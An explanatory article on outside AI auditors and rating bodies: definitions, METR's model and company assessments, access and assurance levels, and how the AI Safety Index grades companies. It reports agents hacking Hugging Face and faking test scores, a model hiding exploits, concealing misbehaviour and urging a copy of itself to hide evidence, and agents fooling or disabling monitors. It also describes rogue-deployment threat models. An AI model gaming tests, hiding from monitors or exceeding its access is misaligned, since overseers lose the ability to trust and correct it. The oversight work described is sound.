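# Independent auditors and raters of AI systems: their influence, their accountability and how they correct errors

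## What are AI auditors and rating bodies, and why does anyone rely on them?

AI auditors and rating bodies are outside organisations that examine AI systems or the companies that build them. Auditors check a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. Rating bodies turn evidence about many systems into scores, grades or ranks. Buyers, journalists, insurers and lawmakers use the results because the developer knows far more about the system than anyone else but has a commercial interest in making it look good.

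### What outsiders cannot see

An AI developer holds the training records, the internal test results, the logs of its own staff's use and the versions it has not released. A hospital that wants to buy the system has only the product and whatever the developer chose to publish. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses two terms from management research for qualities that such a buyer cannot easily observe. Credence attributes, such as whether a system treats different groups of people fairly, show up only over many observations. A single user will rarely notice them, but an organisation that collects thousands of answers through an ordinary account can. Potemkin attributes, such as whether the developer tested the system thoroughly before release, stay invisible from outside however long anyone looks, so checking them requires access from the developer.

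In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time. Developers may run their most dangerous systems only in-house or for selected customers, and they withhold details that criminals could use. As systems grow more complex, their answers reveal less about how the systems produced them. More capable models may also deceive their testers or underperform on purpose.

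A case from November 2026 shows how large the gap can be even after a developer gives outsiders access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, study internal data and interview staff about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted as confidential most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially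 sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

Readers of that assessment still have to trust someone, but that is now METR rather than Anthropic. This is probably an improvement, because METR has less to sell. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

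People also rely on outsiders for practical reasons. Most buyers lack the staff to test an advanced model, and one shared assessment is cheaper than a hundred private ones. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. There is also often little other evidence to rely on. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, told reporters for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. That is compatible with a warning in the same piece from Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, that such results may provide little information about behaviour outside the settings tested.

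### One chatbot, five kinds of examination

Imagine a chatbot that answers hospital patients' questions about their medicines. Its developer claims that a pharmacist approves every update and that dangerous dosing errors are rare. Outsiders could examine it in at least five ways.

| Activity | Definition | Applied to the medicines chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of what a system can do or how it behaves, whoever runs it | A tester asks 2,000 dosing questions and counts 14 dangerous answers, a rate of 0.7% |
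| Audit | A check of a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, resting on evidence the auditor has examined | An auditor asks for the pharmacist's approval of each of the year's 40 updates and finds three missing |
| Rating | A score, grade or rank that lets outsiders compare systems or companies | A rater scores six medicines chatbots and places this one third |
| Certification | A formal statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria | A certifier states that version 4 meets a published standard for medical software |
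| Incident investigation | An inquiry into what a system did in a particular event, and why | A patient takes ten times the right dose on the chatbot's advice, and investigators trace the figure through the logs |

Some of these can be favourable and others unfavourable without anyone having made a mistake. The chatbot could rank first among six bad chatbots. It could have all 40 approvals on file and still give lethal advice, because the auditor checked only the approvals. The 0.7% applies to one version, one set of questions and one way of asking them. A finding's evaluation boundary is the exact version, use, setting and conditions to which it applies.

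Developers are tempted to present a good result as showing more than was tested. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be 100% accurate across all demographic groups, based on a methodology from the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that accuracy had no bearing on the legal and ethical problems with where Clearview got its face data.

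An audit differs from an evaluation mainly in its criteria. The tester who reports 0.7% has not decided whether that is too high. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the international standards bodies use for all kinds of testing and certification, has auditors define the requirements before they start. It also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim about the past is true, such as "a pharmacist approved every update last year". Validation confirms only that a claim about future use is plausible, such as "the chatbot will be safe on a children's ward". Much of what people want to know about AI concerns future use, and no audit can make those claims as certain as a checked record.

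Writers use "certification" more loosely. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the ISO/IEC definition, under which only a third party can certify. A company that vouches for itself issues a "declaration". Cihon and colleagues allow for self-certification but note the conflict of interest. They also describe two ways a certificate can fail. The certifier may approve a chatbot that does not meet the standard, or the chatbot may fully meet a standard that does nothing to prevent overdoses. The second failure is harder to spot because everyone involved has done their job. According to the ISO/IEC text reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, does not by itself create a legal guarantee.

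Incident investigators examine something that has already gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research then worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, recounts in the same report that they found the agents had worked out a universal cheat for a hacking test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. No score on the hacking test would have revealed this, because the agents were trying to fake the score.

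### Who counts as a third party

An assessment is first-party if the chatbot's developer asks it the same 2,000 questions, and second-party if the hospital asks them before signing a contract. A third-party assessor is an organisation outside the developer and its customers.

These categories are not always clear-cut. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant whom the developer controls is still doing first-party work. The same document counts regulators and consumer advocacy organisations as second parties, because they represent users' interests. Raji and colleagues instead treat regulators as third parties, giving the example of US Food and Drug Administration officials checking a medical AI tool before it goes on sale. Another of their third-party examples is Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights impact of its entry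 into Myanmar. They concede that some people would not call such work "external", since the company being assessed pays for it.

The broad sense of "third-party" is more useful for AI, because a strict reading of the ISO/IEC text could exclude government institutes and campaign groups, which do a good share of the work. The drawback is that the term then means an assessor is outside the organization it assesses, but indicates very little about how independent it is.

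### Four decisions in every assessment

An assessor's independence depends partly on who decides which criteria to apply, what evidence to gather, how to judge it, and what to publish. One organisation rarely controls all four decisions.

Criteria can come from a legislature, a standards body, the assessor or the developer. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one criterion was Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Judging a company by its own criteria is a fair way to check whether it keeps its commitments, but it cannot show whether those criteria are good. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own.

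When evidence is private, the developer mostly controls it, deciding which version outsiders see and for how long. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before public release. The two had agreed on five business days, but SecureBio received four and cut the scope of its work, NPR reported. The disclosure standard that SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Raters who work from public material don't need permission, but they can't see private evidence.

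Outside assessors usually make the judgement, and they sometimes disagree with the company they are assessing. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. METR had access to the company's private data and still disagreed in public. This is some evidence of independence, though disagreement on this point did Anthropic fairly little harm.

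The last decision is who controls publication. A developer that can approve, change or block an assessor's conclusions has editorial control, and the other three decisions may then matter little. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, which sells hiring software. It hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product and managed the publication itself, which led to conflicting reports of the audit. Terms vary even within one company. Some of Anthropic's evaluators need its approval to publish, while others can publish without it, subject to redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

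### The main kinds of assessor

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR mostly test models for dangerous abilities. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. METR produced the other three without company involvement, and all three covered Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. So although METR takes no payment, its evaluations of closed models have mostly had the developer's cooperation.

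Commercial testing firms sell similar services. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, is working with Anthropic on model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

Government institutes have public money and, in some cases, access to unreleased models. The best-known is Britain's AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts how successive models perform on tasks such as a simplified version of copying themselves to other computers.

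Public leaderboards rank models on a common measure. LMArena, for example, shows users two answers from unnamed models, asks which is better, and ranks the models by the votes. Scorecards cover companies more often than models. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, publishes letter grades for developers' safety practices, and researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on how much they disclose. The organisations behind leaderboards and scorecards are rating intermediaries, or raters, meaning that they gather evidence about many systems and publish ratings for others to rely on.

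Outsiders sometimes call an assessor's work an audit when it is not one. In early 2023 METR's team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release, and people began to call it an auditor. METR replied in a statement on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers: "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. The testers worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so they had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what they found, and nobody had formally committed to considering their findings before release.

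The testers also had too little access. According to OpenAI's system card, the document that accompanies a new model, they could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never saw the version that went on sale. That version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, and weakness in both areas had limited the earlier versions in the abilities being tested. A buyer who heard the word "audit" would have assumed, wrongly on both counts, that the testers could publish bad news and that they had examined the product on sale.

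The meaning of "audit" is still unsettled. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not exist in December 2025, yet they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Three of the paper's authors work at METR. METR has preferred "assessment", "review" and "investigation" in the titles of its 2026 work. By late 2026 it had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It also had six employees inside Anthropic with roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams.

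## How do outside auditors examine a model or the company that built it?

Outside auditors usually examine an advanced AI model shortly before its release, and they examine only that model. METR calls this the current standard but thinks regular assessment of a whole company is much more promising. In 2026 it did both and published enough about its methods for outsiders to follow most of the steps.

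### Testing a model before its release

Auditors start an evaluation by setting its scope. For Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from September 2026, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI R&D (the research and development of AI) at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that work while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not try to verify whether the model had reached any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also did not assess the model's alignment, which is roughly whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

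The evaluators then need access. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI's June release. OpenAI let METR query the final version through an application programming interface (API), a connection to a model running on the developer's own servers. It also supplied a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions on dangerous answers, and the raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI gave METR a guide to running the model in Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about key claims. This was clearly better access than the same team had in 2023, when it never saw the version of GPT-4 that went on sale.

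In return, evaluators keep information about the models confidential. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and that they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer but presumably also reduces the number of colleagues who can check the work.

METR had API access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and did not state how long it had for Sol. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also reports that outside evaluators of two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, got about a week. According to the paper, evaluators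 with three weeks or less can catch obvious problems but usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. But during a longer window, the developer may keep changing the model and then release a version too different from the one the evaluators tested.

Testers next try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A low score can mean that the model cannot do a task, that it refused, or that the testers gave it poor tools. Using a version without restrictions removes most refusals, and reading the chain of thought helps testers tell a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real limit. Testers also need a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. A better scaffold can raise the same model's score considerably, so any score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

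METR ran Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. It evaluated Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual reasoning on a set of rated arguments. Five tasks are few for judging whether a model would transform the work of an entire company, and METR called the evaluation preliminary. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

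### When the model cheats on the test

Before they trust a score, evaluators have to look for runs in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

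METR normally marks runs in which a model cheats as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. This figure may be too low, because Sol might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

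METR considered none of these numbers robust, so it relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI R&D. It also believed that Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR may well have been right, but its own main measurement contributed little to these conclusions, and some of the evidence it used instead came from OpenAI, the company it was assessing.

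METR had less to report about Sol's alignment. It knew from its own tests and from incidents OpenAI disclosed that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring about OpenAI, because the company had caught and reported the behaviour and so would probably catch worse. It credited three practices: OpenAI did not train against the chain of thought, which would have pushed the model to hide its intentions; monitored internal use extensively; and shared incidents with METR.

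METR could also become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It had grounds for this concern, because in one of the incidents Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. An assessor needs deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model is behaving better or just hiding its misbehaviour better. METR states that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot settle the question.

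### How the result reaches the public

The last step is the report. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text on Sol. Both sides informally understood that they would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

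METR drafted a summary for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR then approved the final text, and Anthropic published it in its own document about the model. In its executive summary, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the model is far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. It adds that Anthropic's internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this.

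"Consistent with" is a fair phrase, but a hurried reader will conclude more from it than a preliminary test on five tasks can support, since the results of a weak test can be consistent with many conclusions.

### What deeper access would let assessors conclude

Evaluators and companies often disagree about how much access is enough, and until recently they had no shared terms for describing it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels of access.

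| Level | What the assessor gets | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Can query the model and read its answers, sometimes with the chain of thought; minimal information about training and safeguards | That a danger exists, if testing turns one up. If it does not, the assessor has only weak evidence of safety |
| AL2 | Can also see the probabilities behind each answer and some internal signals, and can train the model further; substantial information about the developer's own tests | How likely a rare failure is, and roughly how dangerous the model could become after further training |
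| AL3 | Can also inspect and alter the model's internal computations; comprehensive information, including full test reports | Whether the model has abilities or tendencies that questions and answers alone would miss, and whether the developer tested properly |

AL1 is "black-box" access. Its main weakness is that nobody can try every possible question, so the result depends on the testers' skill. Suppose the medicines chatbot recommends a lethal dose once in every 100,000 answers. A tester who asks 2,000 questions has about a 98% chance of never seeing this happen, but it would happen often with millions of patients.

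At AL2, or "grey-box" access, the tester can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word. The tester can then calculate how likely the model is to give a particular lethal answer to a given question, without waiting for the model to produce it. If a model refuses to help make a weapon, an AL1 tester may not be able to tell whether it lacks the knowledge. An AL2 tester can also train the model on suitable examples and see what it can do once it stops refusing. This test matters most when customers or thieves could train the model in the same way.

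AL3, or "white-box" access, lets researchers examine the model's internal workings. They can, for example, look for patterns that correspond to lying, or disturb the model's computations to see whether hidden behaviour appears. The information provided at this level may be as valuable as the access. With the developer's full test reports and transcripts, an assessor can check whether a reassuringly low score reflects a real limit in the model's abilities or inadequate testing. Charnock and colleagues mention that the evaluator Apollo Research found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was concerned that the model might have recognised it was being tested.

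Greater access creates risks for the developer. Outsiders can work out details of a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities alone, and an assessor who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks, for example by keeping the model on their own servers or having assessors come to the office. They suggest that AL1 might be enough for a minor update and AL2 for a model with significantly greater capabilities. They would reserve AL3 for cases such as a step-change in what models can do, or a release decision that depends on the result.

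The levels are a proposal. Charnock and colleagues match them to three phrases in the European code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative"), but the code does not specify what access each phrase requires. In their scheme, all of METR's access to Sol itself counts as black-box, including access to the railfree version and the raw chain of thought. Reuters reported that Anthropic has its own three tiers of access, and that even the top tier, which METR has, excludes model architecture.

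### How much an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. An auditor could inspect every number inside a model, for instance, and still not know who in the company can use it without safeguards. The group's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) therefore grade an audit by how much confidence it justifies and how much the auditor had to assume.

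At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and consider its risks more broadly. At AAL-3, they examine the company's systems and processes and take even less for granted. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

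For the medicines chatbot, an auditor at AAL-1 might read the pharmacist's approvals that the developer sent. An auditor at AAL-2 might interview the pharmacist and choose which records to see. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that nobody had forged the approvals and that the approved version was the one answering patients.

Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice as of January 2026 at AAL-1. They recommend that level as a baseline for all frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are technically or organisationally feasible yet, and want companies and funders to pay for research and pilots to make them feasible. No outside audit of a leading AI company at that time could therefore rule out that the company was lying. Financial auditors also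 struggle with this problem, though they have had much longer to work on it.

The scale warrants some caution because several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems or insure against AI risks, and these would have more work if companies adopted it. An auditor can also claim a level such as AAL-2 more easily than prove it, because the public cannot inspect the access the auditor describes. Even so, the scale makes auditors state what they took on trust, which reports on AI models often leave out.

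### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

A few weeks after Brundage and colleagues published their scale, METR began a pilot with several features of AAL-2. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and how hard such a deployment would be to stop.

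Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, with raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR ran four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also drew on public reports and incidents that companies had disclosed privately.

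METR organised the evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity.

When progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, agents had to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They could do this for programs that would take people weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which a rogue deployment would need in order to last.

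The evidence about motive was mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. METR put little weight on staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, which seems sensible, since a model may act differently when it recognises that a scenario is staged. The remaining evidence shows a motive to cheat on tasks, but it is hard to judge how readily that would turn into a motive to run a hidden deployment.

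As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and agents could disable or fool them. METR was reassured mainly because the most advanced models still relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so a monitor that read the reasoning would probably notice a plot.

METR concluded that internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

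METR could test the models itself, and it measured how well they did on four benchmarks without any written reasoning. But the argument about monitoring also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. If one of those statements were false, the reasoning might look legible to monitors without reflecting how the model reached its answers, and METR would have had trouble detecting that from outside. AAL-4 is meant to rule out this sort of error.

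### The terms that the four companies accepted

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft one week before publication as a courtesy, and in response METR made minor edits to correct or add information. METR had not had this much freedom before, and OpenAI would give it less for the Sol evaluation that June.

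The pilot had weaknesses, most of which are public only because METR described them. A company could leave for any reason until it approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell the public that it had left. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR promised to flag a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any notice in the text.

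The option to leave silently is probably the most serious of these. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn, and the public report would then have covered only companies content with theirs. The four companies in the report evidently stayed, but others may have started and left. METR's home page lists these four and Amazon as companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments. Amazon may have taken part in a different pilot, but because companies could leave silently, readers can't tell.

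METR also disclosed that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes held back an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

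Any careful author drops claims that are both shaky and beside the point. Readers lost more because the report avoided comparing the companies. An investor, a job applicant or a regulator would want to know which of the four has the worst monitoring, and METR was in a better position than almost anyone to give at least a partial answer. A commenter on the Substack version of the report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is hard to dispute while participation is voluntary, although a company that refused to take part would at least have had to explain why its three main rivals had agreed, if people had known it was asked.

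METR stands by its conclusions and says the pilot was not meant to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments, by itself or others, to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

### Before release, during internal use and after deployment

Testing a model before release gives the developer a chance to fix it or decide not to release it. But METR argued in a January 2025 essay, summarised in METR's *Updates*, that models can be dangerous before public deployment and that pre-deployment testing is therefore not an adequate framework for managing risk. Developers use their new models to write code and run experiments before customers see them. If a model tried to copy itself or sabotage a safety test, it might do so during this internal use.

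Assessors who examine how a company uses its models internally can also study its safeguards. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic and playing the part of a misbehaving AI, a test that could not have been done by querying a model through an API. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models brainstorm in a chain of thought that monitors can read, so METR inferred that these models would find the same attack very hard.

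A similar exercise at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another could have let Codex agents bypass security restrictions and act with their user's full permissions.

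Deeper access can also change the answer to a question that a pre-deployment evaluation has already addressed. Six weeks after Anthropic published its system card for Opus 5.5, METR's internal study estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and that its team had not expected substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

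Both documents could be accurate, because Anthropic had denied a sustained doubling due to AI alone, and AI could account for most of a doubling without being enough to cause one by itself. But the card gave a much calmer impression. Even with deeper access, METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together.

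After release, anyone can test the product without asking permission, and real use shows what people do with it. But harm may already have occurred, and outsiders test the model with its safeguards in place. Charnock and colleagues point out that these safeguards can hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of queries can prevent testers from collecting enough data. When something goes badly wrong, as in the Hugging Face hack, investigators may get access to logs that no ordinary tester would see, but only after an event that a good test might have prevented.

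Brundage and colleagues would combine these approaches according to how quickly the thing being audited changes. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture in depth, conduct extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. That seems right in principle, but it would cost far more than giving auditors 10 business days of API access.

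### Why a sound finding can lapse

AI companies change their products constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. The company may have replaced the model or given the same model new tools. For example, a medicines chatbot that could only answer questions in March may be able to place orders with the hospital pharmacy in April. Its dosing errors might be no more frequent than when testers counted them in March, but each one could now reach a patient without anyone reading it first.

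An audit finding can become too harsh or too favourable when a developer changes its safeguards. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it. OpenAI later told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Both their criticisms and their favourable findings may therefore be out of date. Anyone relying on METR's June evaluation of Sol also has to work out whether it still describes the system in use, because in August OpenAI issued an updates document for the GPT-5.6 models with sections on capabilities, self-improvement and safeguards.

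An evaluation's findings about the past stay current longer than its predictions. In one evaluation, METR asked whether AI had already accelerated research at Anthropic during the development of Opus 5.5, and whether Opus 5.5 would accelerate it. The first question covers a fixed period, so later releases cannot change the answer, although better evidence might. The second answer depends on the tools and computing power that Anthropic's staff have when they use the model, so a reader in 2027 should be more cautious about relying on it.

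Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding should state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. METR's Frontier Risk Report partly meets this standard by stating its four-week assessment window in its opening lines and forecasting that the risk would soon grow. METR lists its next risk assessment exercise as running from August to October, so about five months passed between the two windows. Automatic expiry would also require auditors to learn promptly of every relevant change, including changes to models that the public has never seen. Auditors would need either continuous access to the developer's systems or a developer willing to report changes that invalidate a favourable finding.

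## How do rating bodies turn evidence into scores and grades?

Raters mostly work from published documents, questionnaires and tests of publicly available products. They reduce this evidence to a number, letter or rank, and how they do this can affect the result as much as the evidence does.

### How a rater arrives at one number

Suppose a rater wants to compare the six medicines chatbots. It first chooses its indicators, the qualities it will score, such as accurate dosing and protection of patients' records. It then collects evidence on each indicator, perhaps by asking the chatbots test questions and reading their privacy policies. Finally, it scores every chatbot on every indicator, gives each indicator a weight, combines the scores and publishes the result.

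Most raters combine scores with some form of weighted average:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

S is the overall score, n is the number of indicators, each x is a chatbot's score on one indicator, and each w is that indicator's weight. The weights add up to 1, and all the scores must use the same scale, such as 0 to 100.

Two raters with the same evidence can rank chatbots differently, without either making a mistake, because they weight the criteria differently. If chatbot A scores 90 for dosing advice and 50 for privacy, and chatbot B scores 70 and 80, B wins by 75 to 70 when the weights are equal. A rater who gives dosing advice 70% of the weight puts A ahead by 78 to 73. Averaging also lets a strength make up for a weakness, so a chatbot with perfect privacy could earn a respectable score while recommending lethal doses.

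### Grading safety practices by expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives letter grades to nine AI companies. Its fourth edition, from July 2026, has 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators), which covers testing for dangerous abilities
- current harms (9), which covers safety test results, incidents and military use
- safety frameworks (4), the policies in which companies state how they will identify and limit serious risks
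- existential safety (4), or preparation for extreme risks from future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability (4), including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing (10), including public messaging and lobbying

The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026. Most of it was public, but they also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. The staff sorted the evidence by indicator and gave it to seven outside experts, five of them professors. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise.

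The experts give each company one letter grade per domain, rather than a separate score for each of the 37 indicators, and decide how much each indicator should count. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American college scale, in which an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0, and a plus or minus usually moves a grade by 0.3. It averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain results with equal weight.

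Anthropic's domain grades were C+ (2.3), B- (2.7), B- (2.7), D+ (1.3), B (3.0) and B+ (3.3), in the order of the list above. Their simple average is 2.55, but the institute published a score of 2.66. The simple average is also lower than the published score for every other company.

| Company | Overall grade | Published score | Average of the six domain letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.55 |
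| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The institute probably calculated the overall scores from exact domain averages and rounded down only when it assigned letters. A company would then need a full 2.7 for a B-, so Anthropic's 2.66 would earn a C+ even though it is much closer to a B-. This convention is legitimate, but the report's statement that no company scored above a C+ depends on it. The report also grades OpenAI's 2.28 inconsistently, as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text.

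A high grade means that informed panellists approved of a company's practices, based mostly on what the company chose to publish, not that its models are safe. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says that its measures probably understate current harm and that the panellists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

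Letting experts set their own weights makes grading less consistent, which the institute also concedes. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships. But reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, which still got the best grade in current harms.

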